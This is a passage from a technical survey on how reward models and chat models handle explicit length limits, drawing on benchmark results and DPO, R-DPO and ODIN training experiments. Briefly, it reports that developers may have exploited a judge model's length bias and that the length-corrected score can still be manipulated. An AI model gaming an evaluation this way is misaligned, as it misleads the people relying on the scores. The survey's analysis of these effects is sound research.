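1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote two new versions of each chosen answer. Its instructions were to keep the meaning and change the length.
2. GPT-4o then compared each version with the original, to confirm that the quality had not changed.
3. The researchers picked a number between the lengths of the two versions and put a length instruction with that number before the prompt, such as "Answer the following instruction using 100 words or less."

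In the example with a maximum, the shorter version is the correct choice. Both versions have the same content, so the instruction should determine which one is better.

The six reward models scored between 49.0% and 52.9%. Two more, built on Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Instruct version, scored 51.3% and 53.5%. Most of these figures correspond to a test of 312 pairs, on which random guessing would usually score within five or six points of 50%, so none of the eight models did detectably better than guessing.

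#### What a score near 50% means

A reward model that scores near 50% is not necessarily guessing. Cai and colleagues use both "or more" and "or less" instructions, but they do not give the share of each in this test. If the two are equally common, a reward model that always prefers the longer answer will score exactly 50%, because it will be right on every minimum and wrong on every maximum. If nearly all the instructions are maximums, that reward model would score close to zero. A score of 50% would then mean either that the preference for length is weak when the content is the same, or that the instruction partly offsets it. In either case, the reward model does not reliably choose the answer that meets the limit.

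A cleaner measurement would score the same two answers with and without the limit and count how often the preference changes. The researchers did something close to this by raising the limit in eight steps, from 20 words below the length of the shorter answer to 20 words above that of the longer one, and tracking the gap between the two scores. But they published these results only for reward models trained on length instructions, not for ordinary ones.

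The failure might also come from an inability to judge length precisely. The two answers can be close in length, and a model that can't tell 96 words from 104 will fail when the limit is 100. To check whether the models could learn the task, Cai and colleagues trained reward models on additional pairs in which only one answer met the length instruction. They prepared three versions of these pairs. In the first, the answer that met the instruction was the one people had rejected. In the second, it was the one people had preferred. In the third, the researchers removed the question and left only the length instruction followed by "empty prompt".

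On the same test, reward models trained on any of the three versions scored between 85.2% and 95.2%. A model of this size can therefore tell most of the pairs apart, so poor counting can't explain a score of 50%. The scores for the version without questions, 85.5% to 90.7%, are especially informative because those pairs teach only what a length instruction means. Judging a finished text is easier than keeping track of length while writing, so these results are only weak evidence about whether the language model itself can count.

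The gap between 50% and 90% fits the explanation that ordinary preference pairs don't train reward models to compare a response's length with the length requested. The reward models had learned to detect length, since their scores followed it closely, but their training had not connected it with the number in the prompt. In the notation of the worked example, D was positive and P was close to zero.

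#### Less length bias does not bring obedience

Length bias alone does not explain reward models' poor scores on this test, because models trained to reduce that bias still have to learn when a short answer is required. *ODIN* adds terms to the training objective that separate length from quality. Cai and colleagues trained five reward models with this method and gave them the same length instructions. Three scored between 48.7% and 50%, and the others scored 55.5% and 57.7%. Some of these scores are slightly above chance, but all are far below what training on length instructions achieved.

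### How GPT-4o's rewriting could distort the tests

GPT-4o also helped build a quality test in which length gives no clue to the right answer. For each original pair, it wrote two versions of the chosen answer, then expanded the rejected answer until it was longer than one version and compressed it until it was shorter than the other. A program checked the lengths. Always picking the longer answer would score 50% on this test, and the six reward models scored between 54.3% and 60.8%.

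The average score fell only about two points from the original test, from 60.1% to 58.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B's score rose, though Cai and colleagues present the result as a marked decline. If the reward models had relied on length for nearly everything, they should have dropped to 50%. They must have used something else as well, but the rewriting makes it hard to tell whether that was quality.

GPT-4o rephrased the winning answers and expanded or condensed the losing ones, so the two may differ in style. A reward model could detect that difference without judging the content. The rewriting can also change the quality it was meant to preserve. When expanding, GPT-4o was told to add relevant details, which may turn a poor answer into a decent one, and condensing may remove the fact that made an answer useful.

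To check the labels, 20 volunteers each judged ten of the pairs, with instructions to ignore length and format. They agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. The disputed labels, about one in ten, pull every score slightly towards 50%. The high agreement suggests that the people who ranked the original answers were responding largely to content. If length had driven their rankings, volunteers who ignored it should have disagreed far more often on pairs where the longer answer was as likely to lose as to win. With only 200 judgements of rewritten text, this is modest evidence, but it fits the WebGPT result, where the reward model's scores were much more closely related to length than the judges' choices were.

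The test with length instructions is less prone to these problems because both answers in each pair come from the same request to the same model. Its weak point is GPT-4o's comparison of each version with the original. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o has a length bias too. If it judged much longer versions to be better than the originals, those versions would have failed the check, and the remaining pairs would be similar in length, which makes violations harder to detect. That would make the test harder for ordinary reward models, though the retrained ones still passed. The pairs also contain only paraphrases by a single model, whereas in real use the answer that breaks the limit usually contains more information, and a reward model has to rank it lower anyway.

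### Other data, larger models and language-model judges

The result does not depend entirely on OpenAssistant. Cai and colleagues repeated the test with reward models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness. The models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 52.2% and 51.6%. The model built on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct scored 59.4%, which is probably above chance. Ordinary preference data may therefore contain some useful signal about length instructions, but far too little to make a reward model reliable.

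All of these models have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Cai and colleagues list the lack of larger models as a limitation. They nevertheless write in their conference slides that fine-tuned language models "consistently fail" to obey explicit limits, which is a broader claim than tests of small reward models can support.

The known results on larger reward models cover length bias and accuracy, not length instructions. When Singhal and colleagues moved from a 7-billion to a 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy improved only a little. According to an online summary of the ICLR version, Cai and colleagues added two models to their quality test. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 65.6%, better than any of the smaller ones, while one built on Gemma-2-9B-it scored 53.5%, worse than all six in the original comparison. Two models from different families are too few to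 show how size affects accuracy.

It is not yet known whether large, recent reward models take length limits into account. A bigger model may already represent the meaning of "100 words or less" so clearly that a few relevant pairs are enough to make its score reflect the limit. But the Instruct models had already learned to follow instructions before the researchers turned them into reward models, and they did no better on length limits than the base models, so that earlier training evidently did not carry over to the scores. The amount and content of the preference data may also matter more than the number of parameters, since a set of about 2,300 pairs with few length limits gives a model of any size little to learn from.

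The same is true of language models that act as judges. Unlike an ordinary reward model, a judge can be explicitly asked to check the limit, and it can write out its reasoning before choosing. It may still miscount, or favour extra information over compliance with the limit. Hu et al. studied how length affects such judges in general, not whether they penalise an answer for exceeding a stated limit. A program can count the words, so checking the limit doesn't require a judge.

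## How often models break length instructions

A program that counts words can also test finished chat models, including commercial ones whose reward models outsiders cannot inspect. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan and colleagues built two such tests, AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI ("LI" means "length-instructed"). Both check only whether a response stays within a maximum length. The results date from 2024, and developers have since replaced the tested models several times.

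### AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI

AlpacaEval-LI starts from AlpacaEval 2, a collection of 805 general requests that range from brainstorming to mathematics. Three of them already contained a length instruction, so the researchers kept the other 802. The test works as follows:

1. GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 version), Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large (both from February 2024) answer each request with no limit in the prompt.
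2. The word count of the shortest of the three answers becomes the limit, and that answer becomes the baseline.
3. The tested model receives the same request with a sentence in front of it that asks for an answer of that many words "or less".
4. A program counts the words. An answer over the limit counts as a violation and automatically loses to the baseline.
5. GPT-4 compares every other answer with the baseline. It sees the original request but not the limit.

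MT-Bench-LI applies the same procedure to the opening questions of MT-Bench, a set of 80 harder conversations about subjects such as coding, science and role-play. The researchers sampled three limits for each question, which gave 240 prompts.

A strong model has already answered each request in exactly the permitted number of words, so every limit can be met. Most limits are between 50 and 300 words. Since the program has already checked the limit, the judge only has to consider quality. Setting limits this way also means that the baseline answer is always as long as the limit allows. A model that writes 60 words under a 150-word limit is compared with a 150-word answer, and the judge probably favours longer answers. The test therefore gives an advantage to models that stop just short of the limit.

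#### The same models with and without the limit

The researchers also gave the models the original requests and counted how often the answers happened to exceed the same limits.

| Model | Average words, limit not stated | Average words, limit stated | Answers over the limit, not stated | Violation rate, limit stated | Win rate, limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 277 | 187 | 77.1% | 49.3% | 29.2% |
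| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 324 | 182 | 91.1% | 46.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 282 | 180 | 77.8% | 39.0% | 35.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 219 | 183 | 57.8% | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 296 | 162 | 84.8% | 28.2% | 11.3% |
| Mistral Large | 223 | 158 | 49.7% | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 302 | 154 | 84.2% | 10.2% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 303 | 145 | 88.6% | 7.0% | 22.5% |

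With 802 prompts, each violation rate has a margin of error of at most about 3.5 points, so chance cannot explain the gap between 49% and 10%.

All eight models wrote shorter answers when the prompt stated the length limit. The April version of GPT-4 Turbo shortened its average answer by a third but still exceeded almost half the limits. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote longer answers than GPT-4 Turbo by default, but it halved their length when given a limit and exceeded only one limit in ten. Claude 3 Opus had the shortest default answers but exceeded more than a third of the limits. A model's default length therefore does not determine how often it exceeds a stated limit.

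Llama 3 was also preference-tuned, so preference tuning alone does not make a model break half its length limits. These figures cannot show what Meta, Llama 3's developer, did differently.

The same test includes two base models, which were trained only to continue text. Llama-3-8B exceeded 71.6% of the limits, with an average answer of 1,935 words, and Llama-2-70B exceeded 62.6%, with an average of 582 words. These high averages suggest that the models often kept writing instead of ending their answers. Their chat versions exceeded 7.0% and 28.2% of the same limits, respectively. Post-training as a whole made these models much better at staying within length limits, but the comparison does not separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

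The win rates depend on both how often a model keeps to the length limit and how good its answers are, so they don't show which of the two caused a model's losses. Llama-3-70B-Instruct has the highest win rate in the table, at 38.5%, mainly because few of its answers lost automatically for exceeding the limit. Among answers within the limit, it won about 43% of comparisons, while GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) won about 58%.

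On MT-Bench-LI, the violation rate was 44.2% for the April GPT-4 Turbo and 37.9% for Claude 3 Opus, close to their AlpacaEval-LI results. But the rate for Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 10.2% on AlpacaEval-LI to 20.3% on MT-Bench-LI, and the rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 7.0% to 20.0%. How often a model breaks length limits depends partly on what else the prompt asks for. The MT-Bench-LI rates are less certain because the 240 prompts contain only 80 different questions.

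#### Small and large excesses

If the limit is 150 words, a violation rate counts a 151-word response the same as a 450-word one. Some of the narrowest violations may result only from how the program handles contractions.

Yuan and colleagues plot how far each response exceeded its limit for several models but give no average. The other figures suggest that GPT-4 Turbo often went over by a moderate amount. Llama-3-8B-Instruct obeyed 93% of the limits with answers averaging 145 words, so the average limit was probably above 145 words. GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged only 42 words more than Llama's. It therefore seems more likely that GPT-4 Turbo aimed for the limit and overshot than that it answered at its default length.

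The tests have other gaps, some of which the researchers list. They phrase the length instruction in only one way, set no minimum lengths, and measure length only in words. MT-Bench-LI also drops the later turns of each conversation, so it does not test whether a limit given in the first message still holds in later replies.

### Correcting a judge for length

AlpacaEval 2 also has a score that corrects for answer length, but it does not measure whether models follow length instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the score because the ordinary win rate depended heavily on how much a model wrote. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Asking the baseline model to be as concise as possible lowered its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 22.9%, while asking for as much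 detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices. For an answer of length L and a baseline answer of length L₀, it predicts

Pr(judge prefers the tested model's answer) = σ(M + φ × tanh((L − L₀) / s) + I)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, M is the overall difference between the tested model and the baseline, and I adjusts for the difficulty of each request. The middle term is the effect of length, where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for that model. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so a difference of 2,000 words counts for little more than one of 1,000.

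The researchers then set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all requests. Suppose M + I is −0.5 for some request and the length term is 0.8. The regression predicts that the judge chooses the model's answer 57% of the time. Without the length term, the prediction is 38%, an estimate of how often the judge would choose the answer if it were as long as the baseline's.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, standard and detailed prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the gain may partly be chance (p = 0.07). The models that lost the most places were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues regard this as consistent with developers having exploited the judge's length bias.

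The corrected win rate doesn't measure whether a model follows length instructions. Almost none of the requests contains one, and the formula compares an answer's length with the baseline's, not with a number in the prompt. If a user asked for 100 words and got 300, the correction would only estimate how the content would have fared at the baseline's length. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4o had the highest corrected win rate, 57.5%, but broke 39.0% of the length limits on AlpacaEval-LI, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a corrected win rate of 22.9% and broke 7.0%.

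The corrected score also still depends on length. Yuan and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model to follow length limits, then multiplied all the limits by a common factor, from 0.1 upwards. The model's corrected win rate on the same requests varied from 23% to 29%, and they conclude that developers can still manipulate the score. Six points is roughly the gap on that leaderboard between the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral Medium, a larger commercial model.

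But part of the change may reflect differences in quality. An answer cut to a tenth of its normal length often leaves out something the user needs, and a good correction should not hide that loss. The regression removes the judge's average preference for length, but the requested length also changes what the answer contains.

### LIFEBench: targets from 16 to 8,192 words

LIFEBench, published at NeurIPS in 2025, covers minimums and exact targets as well as maximums, and it measures how far each answer misses. Zhang and colleagues collected 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The tasks are 120 open questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 summaries of texts of 10,000 to 15,000 words. They combined each task with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192, and requested each length as an exact target, a maximum and a minimum, which gave 10,800 prompts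 for each of the 26 models.

The basic measure is the Length Deviation:

LD = (length of the answer − requested length) / requested length

An LD of 0.5 means that the answer is 50% too long. Averages of LD can mislead, because an empty answer and one of 128 words to a 64-word request average out at zero. The researchers therefore convert it into a Length Score between 0 and 100:

- if the answer is too long, LS = 100 × exp(−2 × LD)
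- if the answer is too short, LS = 100 × exp(5 × LD)

An exact target uses both formulas. A maximum uses only the first, which penalizes answers that are too long, so any answer within the limit scores 100. A minimum uses only the second, which penalizes answers that are too short. An answer 50% too long scores 37, and one 50% too short scores 8. The appendix gives 22 for the answer that is too long, but the formula would need a factor of 3 instead of 2 to produce that score.

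Under a 150-word limit, an answer of 151 words gets a Length Score of 98.7 and one of 300 words gets 13.5, whereas AlpacaEval-LI counts both as failures. But an average Length Score does not show how often a model breaks the limit. A model that exceeds every limit by 5% averages about 90, and so does a model that stays within nine limits out of ten and writes many times too much on the tenth. Since a violation can lower an answer's score by at most 100 points, an average of 90 shows only that at least 10% of the answers broke the limit. The Length Score also does not measure quality.

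#### Exact targets

The table gives average scores on exact targets for five of the models, all released by spring 2025.

| Model | 16 words | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 87.9 | 79.4 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 58.0 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 74.4 | 67.4 | 37.0 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 |
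| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 57.0 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 69.0 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.0 | 51.3 | 62.6 | 32.8 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

OpenAI's o3-mini becomes less accurate at meeting length targets as they grow. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama are most accurate with mid-length targets, which are close to the lengths that chat models usually write. Models tend to exceed the shortest targets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning missed the 16-word target by 131% on average. An answer can't be more than 100% too short, so this average must come largely from answers that were too long.

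When asked for a minimum length, GPT-4o fell short by an average of 32% at 2,048 words, 65% at 4,096 and 83% at 8,192. Each shortfall corresponds to an answer of about 1,400 words (or Chinese characters), so asking for four times as much text did not produce longer answers. The figures for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 imply similar ceilings, between about 1,300 and 1,600.

Zhang and colleagues attribute many length errors to models' poor estimates of how much they have written. Miscounting alone would not produce such a ceiling, because a model that misjudged its progress should still write more when the target is four times higher. GPT-4o could produce 16,384 tokens, so a technical limit did not stop it either. Some answers at the longest targets were refusals, but a maximum length learned from training data with few very long answers would explain most of the pattern.

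Training two models to write long texts improved their scores at long targets and worsened them at short ones, so it did not make them better at following length instructions in general. LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B scored 26.1 at 8,192 words, against 3.7 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 21.1 at 16 words, against 47.0. LongWriter-GLM4-9B scored 32 points higher than GLM-4-9B-Chat at 8,192 words and 17 points lower at 16 words.

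#### Maximums

Models score much higher on maximums, partly because half the test is easy. An ordinary answer rarely reaches 2,048 words, so almost every model scores above 90 at that limit and above, which raises the averages. GPT-4o averaged 97.0 over all ten limits but scored 89.2 at 128 words, which means that at least 10.8% of its answers broke that limit. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 52.8 at 16 words and 71.0 at 128. Other models of the time followed maximums almost perfectly. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro never scored below 99.7, and o3-mini never scored below 97.9.

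GPT-4o scored higher on maximums than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which averaged 88.8. On AlpacaEval-LI, an earlier GPT-4o had broken nearly four times as many limits as Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The versions and tasks differ, but the scoring methods may also explain part of the reversal, because many small excesses raise a violation rate more than a few large ones do. GPT-4o's average excess of 7% at 128 words and its score of 89.2 would be consistent with about a quarter of its answers running about a quarter over the limit. Llama's average excess at 512 words was 24%, yet it lost only 9.1 points, so a small share of its answers must have been several times too long.

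Reasoning before answering did not help models keep to maximum lengths. LIFEBench compares six pairs, each made up of a model that reasons first and either a close relative or the same model in another mode that does not. The reasoning version scored lower on maximum lengths in all six pairs, by 0.3 points (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 5.7 points (Qwen3-235B). On exact targets, it scored higher in four pairs and lower in two. The published summary stresses the strength of reasoning models, but that strength is largely due to o3-mini's scores.

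#### Language, task and input length

Nearly all the models scored lower in Chinese than in English, and most tended to write too much when the instructions were in Chinese. Nineteen of the 26 models scored lowest on summaries. To see whether the long source texts were responsible, the researchers cut them to under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000 words and over 5,000 words and asked the models to continue them. Scores fell markedly for 21 models as the inputs got longer. Tests with one-line requests, such as most of those in AlpacaEval-LI, may therefore overestimate how well a model follows a limit when the user also supplies a long document.

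### IFEval's length items

Developers often quote scores on IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, when they release a model. Some of its instructions ask for at least, at most or around a certain number of words, or for a number of sentences or paragraphs. Each item is marked pass or fail, so exceeding a limit by one word counts the same as exceeding it by many. The overall score also includes items about keywords, formatting and punctuation, so a model can score well overall and still often miss word counts.

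### Current models

Most figures for 2026 models come from studies of other subjects that happened to include a length instruction. Their results vary widely, partly because the studies use different units.

When asked for a short answer within a word range, recent models stay within it on average. In the June 2026 study, Ghiasvand and colleagues asked nine models for photo critiques of 50 to 150 words. GPT-5.5 averaged 116 words, Gemma-4-31B 122 and Kimi-K2.6 101. The older Llama-3.2-11B-Vision averaged 150.7, just above the maximum, so at least some of its critiques were too long.

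Models seem to count sentences more easily than words. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) checked 6,816 debate turns for which the model was told how many sentences to write. In the baseline condition, 95.6% of the English turns had exactly the right number. But a model can still write more by making its sentences longer, and sentences did get longer when the researchers added an instruction to vary the arguments.

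In *CAVEWOMAN* (June 2026), a study of compressed language, 99.0% of answers exceeded the 15 tokens the prompt asked for. The study also cut every answer off at 20 tokens. The average answer was 19.8 tokens long, so the cutoff ended most of them, and their full length is unknown. Users would rarely set such a limit, and the five tokens between the target and the cutoff are only about four English words.

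Models can also miss exact word counts by writing too little. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (October 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 hit a target of 5 words in 21.6% of cases, 8 words in 0.9%, 10 words in 0.7% and 12 words in none. Its answers averaged under three words whatever the target, far below the 120-token cutoff, and about a tenth were empty. The researchers left both Gemini models out of their main comparisons for this reason. A preference for long answers can't explain the result, which may reflect something odd in the set-up.

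#### A 3,000-word limit for 20 models

The widest comparison of current models, also from October 2026, is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026). It gave 20 models packets of ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and asked for a planning brief of no more than 3,000 words. Each model wrote three or five briefs for each of ten scenarios. The researchers counted the words, then cut overlong briefs at 3,000 before grading them. The table shows 12 of the 20 models.

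| Model | Developer | Briefs over 3,000 words | Average words | Shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 0 of 50 | 2,333 | 2,146 to 2,504 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 of 30 | 2,392 | 2,111 to 2,826 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 17 of 30 | 3,034 | 2,503 to 3,517 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 0 of 30 | 2,034 | 1,482 to 2,668 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 27 of 30 | 3,654 | 2,846 to 7,069 |
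| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 39 of 50 | 2,811 | 101 to 3,798 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0 of 50 | 2,090 | 1,638 to 2,569 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 30 of 30 | 5,239 | 4,326 to 6,940 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 23 of 30 | 4,701 | 2,255 to 8,141 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 4 of 30 | 2,435 | 1,444 to 3,898 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 23 of 30 | 3,315 | 2,703 to 4,429 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 25 of 30 | 3,341 | 2,687 to 3,967 |

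The 20 models exceeded the length limit in 289 of 660 briefs (44%). Seven models never exceeded it, and eleven exceeded it in more than half their briefs. Models from the same company differed as much as models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 5 always stayed within the limit, while the more capable Claude Opus 5 exceeded it in nine out of ten briefs. At Google, only the smaller and newer Gemini 3.8 Flash always exceeded it. Claude Fable 5.1's average is artificially low because a content filter cut off nine of its briefs.

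Without the limit, GPT-6 Astra's briefs averaged 7,084 words, and the shortest had 5,794. GPT-5.4, which also never exceeded the limit, dropped from 5,898 words to 2,111 when the prompt stated it. Both models followed the limit even though their default length was far above it, as Llama 3 did in 2024. They left more than a fifth of the allowed words unused.

Whether models followed the limit also did not depend on long reasoning. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues varied the amount of hidden reasoning for several models. At the lowest setting, GPT-6 Astra used about 24 reasoning tokens, far too few to draft a brief and count its words, but it stayed under 3,000 words in all 30 briefs. Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded the limit in every brief at every setting, even with almost 10,000 reasoning tokens.

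MA-Bench tests planning, and several features make its length limit hard to follow. The prompt asks for twelve kinds of analysis, the documents run up to 243,000 characters, and the grading rewards content but doesn't penalize length beyond the cut. The limit is also about twenty times longer than the typical one in AlpacaEval-LI, so a model that exceeds it might well follow "100 words or less" in a chat. The repeated briefs on each scenario are similar, so 30 briefs provide less information than 30 independent tests.

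The word counts describe these failures better than the violation rates do. GPT-5.6 Luna broke the limit in 57% of its briefs, but its average was almost exactly 3,000 words and its longest brief was 17% over, as one might expect from a model that aims at the limit and leaves no margin. Even the shortest brief by Gemini 3.8 Flash was 44% over. If it were merely imprecise about its word count, some of its briefs should have been under the limit.

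## Training experiments: adding preference tuning and reducing its length bias

In a training experiment, researchers start from one model, change one training step and repeat the length test. This can show whether preference tuning makes a model worse at following length instructions, and whether reducing length bias makes it better. The benchmarks cannot show which training step affects whether a model keeps to a length limit, because they compare finished models whose developers changed many things at once.

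### Ordinary DPO on four Llama models

Yuan and colleagues trained four Llama models from 2023 and 2024 on their 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs, in which the longer answer usually won. They fine-tuned the models on the chosen answers, then ran DPO with β = 0.1. The table gives results on AlpacaEval-LI, with and without the length limit in the prompt. The first two models started as base models, and Meta had already preference-tuned the other two.

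| Model | Average words, limit not stated | Average words, limit stated | Answers over the limit, not stated | Violation rate, limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B after DPO | 211 | 216 | 60.7% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3-8B after DPO | 188 | 202 | 45.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat before DPO | 296 | 162 | 84.8% | 28.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat after DPO | 218 | 135 | 66.8% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct before DPO | 303 | 145 | 88.6% | 7.0% |
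| Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO | 308 | 143 | 86.5% | 7.1% |

After DPO, Llama-2-70B wrote 211 words on average without a limit and 216 with one, so the instruction had no visible effect for a length preference to outweigh. A model that understands a limit but strongly prefers long answers should still write less when the user asks for less, as GPT-4 Turbo did. In the worked example, too, training on a length preference left the instruction's effect on the odds intact. Llama-2-70B's answers after DPO weren't especially long either, since they were shorter than the default answers of Llama-2-70B-Chat, which broke far fewer limits.

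Llama-3-8B wrote slightly longer responses when the prompt stated the limit, and it exceeded the limit 13 percentage points more often, a difference too large to be chance. The published figures don't show why, but the extra sentence at the start of the prompt may have changed the kind of answer the model wrote.

DPO nearly halved the violation rate of Llama-2-70B-Chat, from 28.2% to 15.1%, probably because its answers became shorter in general. Stating the limit cut the average answer by 45% before DPO and by 38% afterwards, so the model did not become more responsive to the instruction. It also won slightly fewer comparisons, 10.4% instead of 11.3%, although fewer of its answers lost automatically for being too long. Among answers within the limit, its win rate fell from about 16% to 12%.

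This result also shows that training on pairs in which the longer answer is usually preferred does not always make responses longer. The OpenAssistant answers were probably shorter than Llama-2-70B-Chat's default responses, since the base models trained on them wrote around 200 words. Imitating these answers could have shortened the model's responses more than the preference for the longer answer in each pair lengthened them.

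DPO barely changed how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct broke the limits, from 7.0% before to 7.1% after. Of the four, this comes closest to testing whether preference tuning harms a model that already follows limits well, but the test is weak. The default length grew by only five words, so the training evidently didn't create much of a length preference. The researchers also chose which version of each model to keep by its average win rate on two sets of validation prompts, one with limits and one without, so they would have tended to discard a version that had become much worse at following limits.

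### The missing supervised-only model

Llama-2-70B broke 62.6% of the limits before any of this training and 65.8% after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The paper has no results for a model that went through supervised fine-tuning alone, so these figures do not isolate the effect of DPO. DPO might have damaged an ability that the supervised step had taught, or neither step might have taught it.

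Comparing a tuned model with its base model is also misleading, because a base model can keep to a length limit by writing almost nothing. The tuned Llama-3-8B violated limits less often than the base model on AlpacaEval-LI (58.1% versus 71.6%) but more often on MT-Bench-LI (50.8% versus 27.9%). The base model won only 2.3% of the MT-Bench-LI comparisons, so it kept to more of the limits there without giving useful answers. Measuring the effect of preference tuning would require testing the same model just before and just after it.

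### Before and after reinforcement learning in 2026

A more recent experiment compares models before and after training, though on instructions in general. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained Qwen3-4B and the open 30-billion-parameter model GLM-4.7-Flash on 13,000 prompts for writing, advice and instruction following. They tested both models on IFBench, a set of instructions that a program can check.

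Reinforcement learning with Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, lowered Qwen3-4B's IFBench score from 29.2 to 26.9 and GLM-4.7-Flash's from 53.0 to 40.1. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on the same prompts with a language model as judge. Its score rose to 33.1 when the judge graded answers against a list of criteria for each prompt, and to 32.9 when the judge gave one overall grade.

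The same kind of training can thus make the same model better or worse at following instructions, depending on where the reward comes from. This fits the formulas, in which a model keeps following an instruction after training if doing so raises the reward. However, the judge was also a much larger model than Skywork-Reward-V2, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered. IFBench covers many kinds of instruction, and Weng and colleagues give no separate score for length, so the losses may be on other kinds of instruction. The three training runs of Qwen3-4B with the reward model gave almost identical scores, but the researchers trained GLM-4.7-Flash only once.

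### Three methods for reducing length bias

If a model exceeds length limits because it has learned to prefer long responses, one remedy is to remove that preference from training. Researchers have tried this by changing the DPO loss, the reward model and the way a loss sums over tokens.

#### R-DPO: a penalty for each token

Park and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and subtract a fixed amount α for each token of the answer. If |y| is the number of tokens, the reward r(x, y) becomes r(x, y) − α|y|. Following the same steps that lead to DPO then gives the loss

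−log σ(β × log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β × log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) + α × (|y⁺| − |y⁻|))

The researchers call this length-regularised version R-DPO. The new term changes how strongly each pair affects training. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. R-DPO with α = 0.01 gives a weight of 0.27 to a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 to a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen, because a preference for length cannot explain those choices.

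In one version of the paper, the term has a minus sign, which would give more weight to pairs with a longer chosen answer and so encourage longer answers. That contradicts the researchers' description of the method. Yuan and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had to reverse the sign before using the formula.

Park and colleagues tested R-DPO on Pythia 2.8B, a small model from 2023, using datasets of dialogues and summaries. In one dialogue run, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, and further training mainly made the answers longer. With R-DPO, length hardly rose and the win rate kept improving over two passes. The final answers were about half as long as those from ordinary DPO and had a higher win rate.

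R-DPO showed its largest gains over ordinary DPO when the models compared had the same average answer length. Its win rate was then nearly 20% higher for dialogue and 15% higher for summaries. But the ordinary DPO models in this comparison had a larger β, which also keeps answers short. When β was equal, R-DPO's length penalty did not significantly change the win rate in either collection.

#### ODIN: separate scores for length and quality

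The reward model in *ODIN* gives two scores from one shared network, one for length and one for quality. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the judges' choices and also minimises

|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The lowest possible value is −1, when the length score follows length perfectly and the quality score is unrelated to it. The developers then discard the length score and use only the quality score in reinforcement learning.

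*ODIN* compared methods fairly by training many models with different settings and plotting the best win score reached at each average length. A stronger KL penalty kept answers from growing longer but lowered their quality. Capping very high rewards helped only after careful tuning, while a fixed penalty per token helped more consistently. The paper's own method gave better answers at a given length than any of these, and its quality score was almost unrelated to length.

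This training does not connect the length of an answer to a number in the prompt. The correlation between quality score and length covers a batch of different prompts, so it can reach the target of zero even if the score does not depend on any length limit. That helps explain why the reward models Cai and colleagues trained with this method stayed close to chance on length instructions.

#### SimPO: an average instead of a sum

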